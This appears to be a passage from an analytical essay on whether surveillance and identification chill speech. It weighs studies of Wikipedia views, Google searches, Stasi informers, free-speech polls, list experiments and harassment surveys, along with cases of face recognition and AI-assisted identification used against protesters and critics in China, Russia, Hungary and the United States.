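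Here b₁ is the trend before the disclosures, b₂ is the sudden change when they came out, and b₃ is the change in the trend. Excluding the article on Hamas, Penney estimated that views had been growing by about 41,000 a month, then immediately dropped by 694,000, or 24 percent, and afterward fell by about 26,000 a month.

He left out the Hamas article because wars in Gaza greatly increased its traffic. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Excluding it was sensible, but with it included, the change in trend is no longer statistically significant. The immediate drop is even larger, at over 30 percent. The evidence for a lasting chill therefore depends on excluding one article, and the data end 14 months after the disclosures.

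Total views of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15 percent in June 2013, which could account for more than half of the drop. To isolate the rest, Penney compared the 30 terrorism articles that people considered most sensitive with articles that should not have worried anyone.

| Articles | Immediate change in views |
|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | −26% |
| 25 on domestic security, such as government agencies | −3% |
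| The same group without two articles that had extreme months | −19% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | −2% |
| 26 of the most popular on Wikipedia | −7% |

The contrast with infrastructure is striking, but the contrast with domestic security depends on the statistical method. Penney describes the 19 percent fall for the security articles as not statistically significant, although the appendix gives it a p-value of 0.01, which would normally count as significant. When he corrected for similarity between neighboring months, that fall shrank to 7 percent and was no longer significant, while the fall for the terrorism articles stayed at 25 percent. The corrected figures are probably better, and they support his argument.

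### Whether the news explains the fall

Readers may have lost interest in terrorism. On April 15, 2013, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, and many people probably looked up terrorism and homemade explosives that month and the next. Their interest would have faded by summer with or without Snowden. In a model with a single break in June, a spring surge followed by a return to normal could look like a sudden chill. The comparison with infrastructure would not rule this out, because the bombing gave people no special reason to read about infrastructure.

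The leaks might also have drawn news coverage away from terrorism. The model also doesn't adjust for the season, although students use Wikipedia less in summer. The period before the disclosures includes one summer, while the shorter period after them starts in one summer and ends in another.

A version of this dispute reached court. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 and later used Penney's analysis as evidence that surveillance had harmed it. The government's statistician replied in Salzberg (2019), *Second Salzberg Declaration*, which calls the model "deeply flawed" whether applied to all the articles together or to each separately. Salzberg did not reject interrupted time series in general. The case ended because the government invoked state secrets, so no court decided which expert was right.

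Daily figures could help show whether fear of surveillance caused the drop. If it did, views should have been steady until the first stories appeared and then fallen within days, whereas fading interest in the Boston bombing should have started the decline in late April. Penney used monthly totals, which hide this difference, although his source also recorded views by day.

### Google searches in eleven countries

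Alex Marthews, who ran a privacy campaign group, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already studied Google searches. Tucker describes the work in a note published by Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Marthews expected to find an effect and Tucker did not, which is a better starting point than if they had agreed.

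"Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior" examined 282 search terms, which people had rated by how likely each was to get a user into trouble with the government or with a friend. It used weekly figures for 2013 from Google Trends, which reports how popular a search is, for the United States and its ten largest trading partners. After news reports that June revealed PRISM, a US government surveillance program, American searches for the terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by around 5 percent.

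In the other countries, people on average also searched less for personally sensitive terms, such as "eating disorder". Americans did not, according to Priceonomics. Fading interest in terrorism can't explain the drop in the other countries, so it gives some support to a chilling effect. But the data cover only one year, so they can't show whether people search less for health topics every summer, for example because schools are closed.

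StatsChat (2014), a statistics blog, called the drop in American searches small but definite, and noted that other categories of search terms had fallen similarly. That makes it harder to attribute the drop to fear of the government. Google Trends also measures each term's share of all searches, so the figure for "anthrax" can fall because people search more for other topics, such as football.

Penney found a decline that continued for more than a year, while Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the dip in Google searches was short-lived. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a chapter written with Marthews, Tucker argues that the debate can now move on from whether surveillance has a chilling effect to what should be done about it. That seems premature based on these two studies. A small, temporary effect is quite likely, since both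 studies found a decline and Tucker had not expected one, but neither rules out the news or the season as the cause of a larger decline.

Even a small effect would be notable, because the readers faced no accusation and hardly any of them had reason to think that an official would ever look at their records. A nurse who criticizes her hospital has to worry about someone who knows her and can fire her. But she may also care a great deal about staffing, while a reader loses very little by skipping an encyclopedia article. The Wikipedia and Google figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many people like her would stop writing.

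### Informers in East Germany

The longest-lasting effects that researchers have linked to surveillance come from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, relied on people instead of software. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 142,000 unofficial informers, ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbors and friends. People they reported could lose a promotion or a university place, and sometimes their relatives suffered too.

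Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether areas where the Stasi had more informers were still different after Germany reunified in 1990. Simply comparing areas would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. The researchers needed differences in surveillance that were unrelated to the local population.

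East Germany was highly centralized, and its 15 districts had no power to make laws. But each district's Stasi office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some recruited informers more heavily than others. Neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have similar people, industries and laws but different numbers of informers.

In the 2019 version of the study, Lichter and colleagues compared such pairs of counties. They also predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, and used that prediction instead of the actual share. This removes differences that arose because one county was unusually rebellious or had an unusually keen local officer. They took outcomes from a survey that had interviewed East Germans since June 1990, and assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

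The average county had 38 active informers for every 10,000 people. The effects below are for an increase of one standard deviation, or 14 informers per 10,000 people.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Interest in politics | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Political engagement | −0.18 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
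| Monthly income | −€84 |

Heavy surveillance could instead have raised turnout, since people who had lived under it might have been especially eager to vote once they were free to. The researchers measured trust in 2003 and 2008, so the effect on trust seems to have lasted more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved.

This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation, but the study relies on district borders adding to the variation in informer numbers, and they added only a little. Neighboring counties in different districts differed by an average of 15 informers per 10,000 people, compared with 12 for neighboring counties in the same district.

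Lichter and colleagues also used records from the 1920s and 1930s to check whether the paired counties had differed before East Germany existed. They found no significant differences in turnout, unemployment or religion, but the margins of error were so wide that they could have missed a prewar difference as large as some of the effects in the table.

AI attribution may do less damage to trust between people than the Stasi's methods did. An East German who learned of her file might discover that a close friend had written it, whereas software can match a nurse's comments to her newsletter article without any friend informing on her. However, the Stasi's files were closed to the public, while anyone can use an AI agent to look into a neighbor. If people came to suspect their colleagues of doing so, some of the same distrust could return.

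The study measured what people were like after the surveillance ended, and nobody has comparable data on what they left unsaid while it lasted. The lower interest in politics may matter most for public discussion, because people who have stopped caring about politics have less to say even after the danger passes, when those who were frightened may speak up again.

### What people tell pollsters

The best-known figures on self-censorship in the United States come from a question that the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked in 1954, when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists. Stouffer asked people whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to, and about 13 percent said they did not. *Keeping Your Mouth Shut* (2023), by James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland, reports that this share had reached 20 percent by 1987 and 40 percent by 2019.

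The threefold rise between 1954 and 2019 probably reflects a real change in how people feel, but it doesn't show that Americans tripled the number of opinions they keep to themselves. They probably didn't have three times as much to fear in 2019 as in 1954, when people were losing their jobs over their political beliefs. The question's wording may explain part of the rise, since "as you used to" measures change. A Black sharecropper in Mississippi in 1954 had never been able to speak freely about white rule, so he could truthfully say that he felt as free as ever. A professor who now avoids one subject she used to discuss would count as less free, although she can say far more than he could.

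Gibson and Sutherland found that people who thought the government was repressive were only slightly more likely to say they felt less free. The main worry seemed to be that they would lose friends or the goodwill of their family and neighbors if they expressed an unpopular opinion. In the terms used for identity rules, Americans seem more concerned about connectedness than about traceability by the state. AI attribution could increase their concern about connectedness by letting people they know find what they write elsewhere.

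The Allensbach Institute has long asked Germans a similar question. In 1990, 78 percent said that people could express their political opinions freely. By 2023 only 40 percent did, while 44 percent thought it better to be careful. German law changed far less than these answers did. But the question is about what people in general can do, so the answers may partly reflect news stories about other people getting into trouble.

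Recent surveys of American students report even higher figures. Forest Romm and Kevin Waldman interviewed 1,452 undergraduates at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan between 2023 and 2025. They reported that 88 percent had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. This is preference falsification, which goes further than staying silent. But the students were not a random sample, and someone who had pretended once, to please one teacher, would count the same as someone who did it every week. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how distorted discussion is in the average seminar.

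Events can also quickly change how people answer these surveys. In September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The following month the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates, and close to half said they had become less comfortable discussing controversial subjects in class. The threat in this case was violence against people who speak under their own names, and making speakers easier to identify would not reduce it.

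### Whether people in the minority really go quiet

Surveys can also test the spiral of silence more directly, by measuring whether people who think others disagree with them are less willing to speak. A 2018 meta-analysis by Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 such studies, with more than 27,000 participants. The average correlation between perceiving support for one's opinion and being willing to express it was about 0.10.

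If half of all people spoke up, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that about 55 percent of those who felt supported did so, compared with 45 percent of those who felt outnumbered. So the effect exists, but most people who would speak in friendly company would also speak in unfriendly company. The effect was stronger when people talked to family, friends or neighbors about issues that affected them personally, which fits Gibson and Sutherland's finding about whom people fear.

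A small average effect could still start a spiral, but most of the studies measured people only once, so they can't show whether this happens. Causation could also run the other way, since people who talk a lot about their opinions may find more people who agree with them. To detect a spiral, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and check whether each fall in visible support was followed by more silence.

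### How surveys and records can both be right

The surveys suggest that self-censorship is very common, while the records of behavior suggest changes of a few percent, or perhaps a quarter for the most sensitive subjects. Both could be accurate. Suppose 100 people each have 50 political conversations a year, and 40 of the people hold back in just one conversation each. A pollster would find that 40 percent of people censored themselves that year, while a researcher who counted conversations would find that people held back in 40 out of 5,000, or 0.8 percent.

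The number of posts can also drop sharply while a national survey shows no change. On the South Korean political forum covered by the real-name law, frequent posters wrote more than three-quarters of all posts, so a few dozen of them could have caused such a drop if they had stopped posting.

People are also poor judges of their own behavior. Penney mentions a large body of research on the "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it. He asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of his 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint, so the typical person thought avoidance unlikely. Only seven topics scored above 3, including car bombs and biological weapons. Penney emphasizes that respondents rated avoidance as more likely than trouble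 with the government, but their answers give little reason to expect views to fall by a quarter.

Surveys also miss some of the people who are most afraid of exposure, because they may refuse to take part or may give safe answers. If AI attribution makes people doubt that any survey is anonymous, this problem will get worse, and surveys could show less self-censorship while it is increasing.

### Recovering opinions that people hide

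A list experiment estimates how many people hold an opinion without asking any of them to state it directly. Suppose a union wants to know how many of a hospital's nurses think the director should resign. It randomly divides 1,000 nurses into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I drink coffee at work." The second group sees the same four and a fifth, "I think the director should resign." Nurses in both groups report only how many of the statements are true of them.

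If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.5, the extra statement must have added 0.4 on average. So about 40 percent of the nurses want the director to resign. If only 15 percent say so when asked directly, roughly 25 percent are hiding their opinion.

This protection holds even if the answers are not anonymous. Someone who stole the survey and used AI to match every answer to a name would learn only that a particular nurse had said "three". But nurses who answer "five" reveal that they want the director to go, because all the statements must be true of them, and nurses who answer "zero" reveal that they don't. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to be all true or all false of the same person.

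This protection makes the estimate less precise. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 12 percentage points. The nurses' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 52 percent. A direct question to the same 1,000 nurses would have a margin of about 2 points, but it would measure only what they were willing to admit. List experiments also can't show which nurses are hiding their views.

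*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, found that more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments. The results also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40 percent of citizens from protesting against the government.

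In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues used the same method in early 2015 and estimated that about 80 percent of people supported Vladimir Putin, within 10 points of the share who said so when asked directly. They concluded that his popularity was largely real. When they repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, their estimates were 10 to 20 points below the polls. But the method also gave estimates that were too low for statements nobody had reason to lie about, apparently because people miss items when a list gets longer. Frye and colleagues judged that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

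That warning also applies to the Chinese figures, since a longer list could make support for the party look lower than it is. But this effect probably can't explain a gap of 20 to 40 points, and some respondents may have been too frightened to answer honestly even with a list.

In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020), Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor compared list experiments with direct questions on many subjects. They found that people's tendency to hide their answers usually changed the results by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects by almost nothing. Most people therefore appear to say what they think in most surveys, at least to a stranger who promises confidentiality, though large-scale preference falsification may be common where the state punishes opposition. People may also behave differently in front of colleagues, as Braghieri's students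 did when they thought other students would see their answers.

### People silenced by abuse

All of these studies look for people who stay silent because someone might identify them. Abuse also silences people, and identification would remove the anonymity that hides some of the abusers.

In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 41 percent of American adults said they had been harassed online, and 25 percent said they had experienced severe harassment, such as stalking or physical threats. Slightly more men than women reported harassment overall, but 16 percent of women said they had been sexually harassed online, compared with 5 percent of men. Nearly seven in ten lesbian, gay and bisexual adults reported harassment, compared with about four in ten straight adults.

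Many targets of online abuse respond by saying less. In a 2017 survey of 4,000 women in eight countries, commissioned by Amnesty International, 23 percent had experienced online abuse or harassment. Of the women who had experienced it on social media, 76 percent had changed how they used those platforms, and 32 percent had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. In a later survey of women journalists by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, 30 percent said they responded to online violence by censoring themselves on social media.

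Abuse also silences people who only see it happen to others. In Pew's 2017 survey, 27 percent of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else being harassed, and 13 percent had stopped using an online service for the same reason. A 2016 survey by the research institute Data & Society found that 27 percent of American internet users sometimes held back from posting for fear of harassment. Among women under 30, the share was 41 percent.

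These figures have the same weaknesses as the surveys about feeling less free to speak. "Decided not to post something" could mean withholding one joke or giving up a political career, and nobody has checked the answers against what people actually posted. But it would be inconsistent to accept self-reports of fear of the government and dismiss self-reports of fear of harassment. The numbers for harassment are at least as large, and the people who fear it have often already experienced it.

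Citron and Penney argue that laws against harassment can increase the total amount of speech. Such laws deter some abusers and show victims that society takes their side, which may encourage people to speak even if the police rarely enforce the law. In a survey they report, women said that a law against online harassment would make them more willing to take part online. The survey asked about an imagined law, so it has the same limits as Penney's work on imagined surveillance, but it weakens the common assumption that every legal restriction on speech reduces speech.

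The argument supports identifying harassers more than identifying everyone. After a complaint, a court can order a platform to reveal who is behind one account without identifying other users. General identification could also expose the targets of abuse to the people they are hiding from.

Much abuse would continue even if AI could identify anyone. In Pew's 2017 survey, only about half of the people who had been harassed said the latest incident involved a stranger or someone whose real identity they did not know. The others could name at least one person responsible, and being known had not deterred that person.

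### Which silence is larger

Nobody has measured the two kinds of silence together, but a rough calculation shows what matters. Let *a* be the share of people who hold back because of abuse, *d* the share of that abuse that identification would stop, and *r* the share of those people who would start to speak once it stopped. Let *f* be the share who would go quiet for fear of being identified. To keep the sum simple, assume that *r* already allows for abuse that continues. Identification then increases the number of speakers only if

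*a* × *d* × *r* > *f*

The Data & Society survey gives a value of 27 percent for *a*. South Korea's real-name law was followed by a fall of about 28 percent in the share of posts with swearing, which gives a crude value for *d*. If half of the people would then speak (*r* = 50 percent), identification would bring back about 3.8 percent of users. In the Korean data, the share of existing users who posted again the next month was about 6 percentage points lower than in the year before the law, so on these numbers the forum loses more speakers than it gains.

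But small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If identification stopped half of the abuse, it would bring back 6.75 percent of users, slightly more than it drove away. The value of *r* is a guess, swearing is not the same as harassment, and some of the Koreans who left may have been abusers whose departure was no loss. The calculation also counts a person who holds back one comment the same as a person who leaves for good. We would need better figures for *d*, *r* and *f* to tell whether abuse or identification silences more people.

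A platform could get those figures with an experiment. It could verify users' identities in some randomly chosen local forums, leave others unchanged, and follow the same people for at least a year. Before the change, a confidential survey would ask whether they had been harassed, what opinions they kept to themselves and whom they were afraid of. If more harassed users started posting than frightened users stopped, the abuse that verification prevents would silence more people than the fear it causes. A third set of forums should have stricter moderation but no verification. If equal numbers of harassed users started posting there, moderation would achieve the same benefit without the added fear.

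The researchers would need to report who left and who returned as well as the totals. Suppose 50 women who had left because of threats came back, and 50 employees who had been writing about safety at work stopped posting. The number of speakers would be unchanged, but the forum would have lost one group's knowledge and gained another's, and researchers couldn't tell from a count of posts whether that was a good exchange.

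## Protesters and critics identified with AI

Surveys can show that people fear identification, but not what happens when a government or a crowd tries to find someone. The evidence on that comes from one large statistical study from China and a growing number of cases. In many of those cases, people did more of the identifying than software did.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines what each of 344 Chinese prefectures, the level of government below a province, bought after local unrest. It uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. The purchases come from government records of 28,023 contracts between security agencies, mostly police, and companies that make face recognition software.

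Security agencies bought more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in face recognition purchases. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

This reaction makes it hard to tell whether the software works. If police buy more of it where there is more unrest, places with a lot of it will tend to have more unrest, even if it prevents some. The researchers needed a cause of unrest that doesn't depend on what the police own, so they used the weather, which affects how easily people can gather and police can respond. They took 18 measures, such as thunder, rainfall and visibility, and combined them with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day.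 A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. This gave every prefecture a quarterly score for how favorable conditions were to unrest.

They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where security agencies already had more face recognition. Leaving out smaller terms, their main estimate was:

unrest = 0.92 × conditions − 0.23 × conditions × face recognition

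Where agencies have an average amount of face recognition, conditions one standard deviation more favorable to unrest raise it by 0.92 standard deviations. Where agencies have one standard deviation more face recognition than average, the same conditions raise unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

| What local agencies had bought | Unrest produced by favorable conditions |
|---|---|
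| Face recognition for security agencies | About a quarter lower |
| Face recognition and high-resolution cameras | At least half lower |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| Face recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear reduction |

The last row is evidence against the idea that modern, well-run local governments simply tend to both buy more AI and have calmer citizens. The result for cameras alone is consistent with ordinary cameras' weak record of reducing crime.

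Given the margin of error, however, the true reduction from face recognition could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Security agencies also chose when to buy the software, so something else they did at the same time might explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues checked police hiring and past unrest, and neither explained it. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

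The study can't show how face recognition reduced unrest. It may have deterred people, who stayed home because they expected the police to identify them, or it may instead have helped the police find the organizers first. It is also doubtful that the result counts as better behavior, since the "demands" in the data include requests for material aid or policy changes.

### A lone protester in the Moscow metro

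In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. According to *Glukhin v. Russia*, a summary on the Estonian human rights site inimoigustegiid.ee, police found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel during routine internet monitoring. Glukhin said they then used face recognition to identify him from screenshots, collected footage from the stations he had passed through, and located him several days later with live face recognition. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about $300, for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration.

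In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that using face recognition to arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on free expression and assembly. The court held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, but it did not ban the technology. Cocito's *Glukhin v. Russia* (2024) explains that the ruling requires detailed rules and safeguards against arbitrary use, so a government that writes careful enough rules may still be able to identify some protesters.

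Russia had left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, in 2022, so the ruling did little for Russians. By August 2023 campaigners knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used face recognition against dissenters. In 141 of them, police had detained someone as a precaution, which can reduce turnout at a protest without making anyone less willing to join it.

### The banned Pride march in Budapest

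In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it an offense to hold or attend assemblies such as the annual Pride march, and allowed police to identify attendees with face recognition. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) calls Hungary the first European Union country to outlaw assemblies on LGBTI themes. Marchers risked fines of about €16 to €500, according to *Hungarian Pride parade ban*, and organizers risked up to a year in prison. The government said it was protecting children's moral and spiritual development.

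*Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, which campaigned against the law, says the law risked deterring people who knew police might scan and punish them. The march that June still drew a record crowd, with estimates ranging from more than 100,000 to 300,000 people.

The mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, had given people some protection by registering the march as a municipal event, which he argued needed no permit, according to Daily Maverick's *Hungarian prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organising Pride march* (2026). In July the police announced that they would not pursue the marchers. Prosecutors instead charged Karácsony in January 2026 and, the following month, Géza Buzás-Hábel, a teacher who had organized a march in Pécs. They did not need face recognition to identify either man, because both had organized their marches openly.

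Viktor Orbán's government lost the election in April 2026. In June prosecutors dropped both cases, citing a European Court of Justice ruling that Hungary's "child protection" law was incompatible with EU law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride Related Charges* (2026). That month's Pride march went ahead without restrictions, and Washington Blade's *Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march* (2026) describes a smaller crowd than the year before. Many people probably marched in 2025 because of the ban.

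Nobody can say how much the threat of face recognition, as distinct from the ban, added to the 2025 crowd. The threat may also have kept some people away. The record turnout doesn't rule out that thousands of teachers or civil servants decided to stay home.

### Foreign students and professors in the United States

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for the Palestinian group Hamas. The best evidence of how officials chose their targets comes from a trial that July, in a lawsuit that the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association brought over the arrest and deportation of noncitizens who joined pro-Palestinian protests. That evidence includes little about AI.

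Judge Young's *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (2025) describes a process that relied on people. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told an intelligence office to review the names on Canary Mission, a private website that lists more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The office's head, Peter Hatch, testified that a small team would have needed six months. He therefore took analysts from units that dealt with terrorism, cybercrime and trade. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the people listed, and the State Department decided what to do about them.

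Hatch's problem was practical obscurity, the difficulty of finding and compiling scattered information, and AI could largely remove it. In the experiment on AI-written dossiers, each dossier cost about $100. At that rate, 5,000 would cost around $500,000. Producing them would take no analysts away from counterterrorism, but they would contain errors that someone would have to find.

The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the policy was "not about free speech". He argued that nobody has a right to a visa, and accused protesters of vandalism, supporting Hamas and shutting down universities. A senior consular official, John Armstrong, testified that mistakes in this work could lead to attacks like the Boston bombing. Hatch said his analysts were looking for violence, incitement and money sent to terrorist groups, which are proper subjects for an investigation. But their report on Mahmoud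 Khalil, a permanent resident and protest leader at Columbia University, noted no criminal history. Officials cited a protest where people had handed out Hamas fliers, without evidence that Khalil had handed out any.

Young concluded that Rubio and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had deliberately set out to chill the speech of noncitizens. The professors' testimony shows that the two officials had some success. Nadje Al-Ali, a permanent resident who teaches at Brown University, became afraid when she learned of Khalil's arrest. She canceled trips abroad, abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel, and stopped joining protests. She said she would resume this work if the policy ended.

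The testimony is better evidence of fear than most surveys provide, because witnesses described particular things they had given up and faced questions from the government's lawyers. Suing through associations also avoided the problem that silenced people seldom go to court. But the plaintiffs chose the witnesses, so the testimony can't show how many noncitizens reacted the same way.

In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. The order also gave the associations' members a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court suspended that part. By late November both sides had filed their arguments and were waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

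A second lawsuit focuses more on AI. In October 2025 three labor unions, including the United Auto Workers and the Communications Workers of America, sued the Departments of State and Homeland Security with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. According to EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), the unions allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for opinions it dislikes.

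The unions surveyed their members for the case. Among respondents who knew about the program, over 60 percent at the UAW and over 30 percent at the CWA said they had changed what they did on social media. Among noncitizens, the figures were over 80 and over 40 percent, according to beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance*. Respondents most often said they had changed activity related to criticism of the Trump administration. EFF says one member decided not to report stolen wages. EFF's *Supplemental Amended Complaint* (May 2026) adds that members have given up leadership posts and stayed out of union elections.

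The totals are weak evidence, because the unions collected them for their own lawsuit and worried members were probably more likely to reply. The difference between noncitizens and members as a whole is more informative. Both unions found that noncitizens, who had the most to lose, had changed their behavior more, as deterrence theory predicts. On October 1, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, EFF (2026) reported. The unions still have to prove that the program works as they say.

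### Critics and observers of immigration agents

Homeland Security has also tried to identify people, including citizens, who criticize or film its immigration agents. It often does so without AI, by sending technology companies administrative subpoenas, which demand records without a judge's approval. In September 2025 it asked Meta who ran Montco Community Watch, a set of accounts that posted sightings of agents in Pennsylvania. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the demand, and the department withdrew it in January 2026 before a judge could rule. The following month the *New York Times* reported that the department had sent hundreds of such subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and other companies, which had complied with some.

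The department says it is protecting its officers from threats and from people who publish their personal details. The danger is real. In July 2025 an attacker shot a police officer outside an immigration detention center in Alvarado, Texas. Police have good reason to visit someone who posts a credible threat to shoot an agent, and identifying that person quickly could save a life. But the *Washington Post* reported that one subpoena concerned a retired man who had emailed a government lawyer, urging him to be careful with the life of an Afghan asylum seeker. Agents then came to the man's home. A judge could easily tell that email from a threat, but a judge will review the subpoena only if the company tells the user about it and the user finds a lawyer in time.

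Agents on the street do use AI. An app called Mobile Fortify, which 404 Media revealed in 2025, lets them point a phone at someone's face and search government databases for a match. The department describes it as a tool for checking identity and immigration status, but people who observe the agents say it has been used on them too. Nicole Cleland, who followed agents by car near Minneapolis in January 2026, said in a court declaration that one of them addressed her by name and told her they had face recognition. Three days later she lost her membership in a program for faster airport checks. Her account doesn't prove that the app identified her, since the agents could have got her name from her license plate. It also doesn't prove that she lost her membership because of the encounter.

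In Maine that month, an agent filming an observer told her that he had "a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The department denied having any such database. Even if it has none, people are deterred by the risk they think they face, as in the Danish DNA study.

### Identification by private crowds

Private citizens can identify strangers without a warrant or a subpoena. After Charlie Kirk's killing in September 2025, activists collected posts that celebrated the killing, joked about it or criticized Kirk, and sent them to the writers' employers. Vice President JD Vance encouraged people to do this. By November, employers and schools had fired, suspended or otherwise punished more than 600 people, according to a Reuters count.

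AI seems to have played little part in this. Many people had posted under their own names, so a crowd could identify them with screenshots and a search engine. In the terms used for the nurse's comments, these people were already traceable, and the crowd raised connectedness by showing their employers what they had written for friends. An agent that can link pseudonymous accounts to names would let a similar crowd expose people who had tried to keep their names separate from their posts.

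A school has good reason to worry about a teacher who praises a murder. But the campaign also targeted people who had condemned the killing and criticized Kirk's opinions. The First Amendment partly protects public employees, and some of them got their jobs back. Within weeks, a judge ordered the University of South Dakota to reinstate an art professor. But most private employers can legally fire people for what they post.

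The episode is some evidence against Zuckerberg's claim, because hundreds of people used their real names to write things that many readers found cruel. The firings may well have made others more careful, but they probably also discouraged people who had only wanted to disagree with Kirk.

The Associated Press reported in March 2025 that activists had used face recognition to identify a masked protester at a New York rally against Israel, then circulated her name and employer. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, volunteers calling themselves Sedition Hunters used face-search websites to identify rioters and passed the names to the FBI, which led to arrests. This is one of the best examples of a legitimate use, because the volunteers were tracing violence and gave their evidence to an agency that had to test it in court. The riot also gives little support to the idea that the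 risk of being identified deters people, since many of the rioters filmed themselves, apparently because they thought they were in the right.

Crowds can accuse the wrong person. In January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis. People used AI to generate pictures of the agent without the mask, and the name "Steve Grove" spread online. The software had invented the lower half of the face. At least two men with that name, including the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, had to deal with the accusation. Citizens who try to identify an agent from an invented face gain none of the power over the authorities that Brin hoped for.

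Even a serious crime may not require AI. The FBI published images of the suspect in Kirk's killing, and his own family recognized him.

### Why some people went quiet and others marched

The size of the penalty explains part of the difference. A marcher in Budapest risked a fine of up to €500, while Al-Ali risked losing her home and career in the United States.

A larger crowd also lowers each marcher's risk of being fined. If the Hungarian authorities could issue and defend only 2,000 fines, everyone in a crowd of 2,000 could expect one, but each marcher in a crowd of 200,000 would have a 1 percent chance of a fine and an expected cost of at most €5. Glukhin lacked this protection because he protested alone with his cardboard figure.

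AI could weaken this safety in numbers, because software can match 200,000 faces almost as easily as 2,000. Officials would still have to send the fines, answer the appeals and face the voters. At €500 each, fining everyone would have meant demanding €100 million less than a year before an election. In Daymude and colleagues' model, an authority that dislikes punishing people also gives way when too many defy it at once. A government that doesn't have to win elections, or that can collect fines automatically, has less reason to give way.

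People also need to know that others will come. The mayor's public support and the publicity about the ban led people in Budapest to expect a crowd. Foreign professors deciding whether to publish an article had no way to act together, and each could assume the government would deal with them individually.

Khalil's arrest both frightened noncitizen professors into silence and brought thousands of people out to demand his release. Citizens could protest without risking deportation. A count of demonstrators might therefore have shown more dissent after the arrest, even though the people the policy targeted had become less able to speak for themselves.

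### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding victims, preventing an imminent attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Attending a banned march is not grounds for using it. The limits on searching recorded footage afterward are looser, and a fine that arrives a month later may deter protesters as much as one that arrives the same day.

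The United States has no federal law on police use of face recognition, so the limits come mainly from the Constitution. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous leaflets, and in 2018 it held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. State courts often require people who sue an anonymous commenter to show some evidence before a platform has to name her. But the last two rules apply when someone asks a company for its records. A hospital that used AI to identify the nurse would not need the website's records, so no judge would see the case before the hospital fired her.

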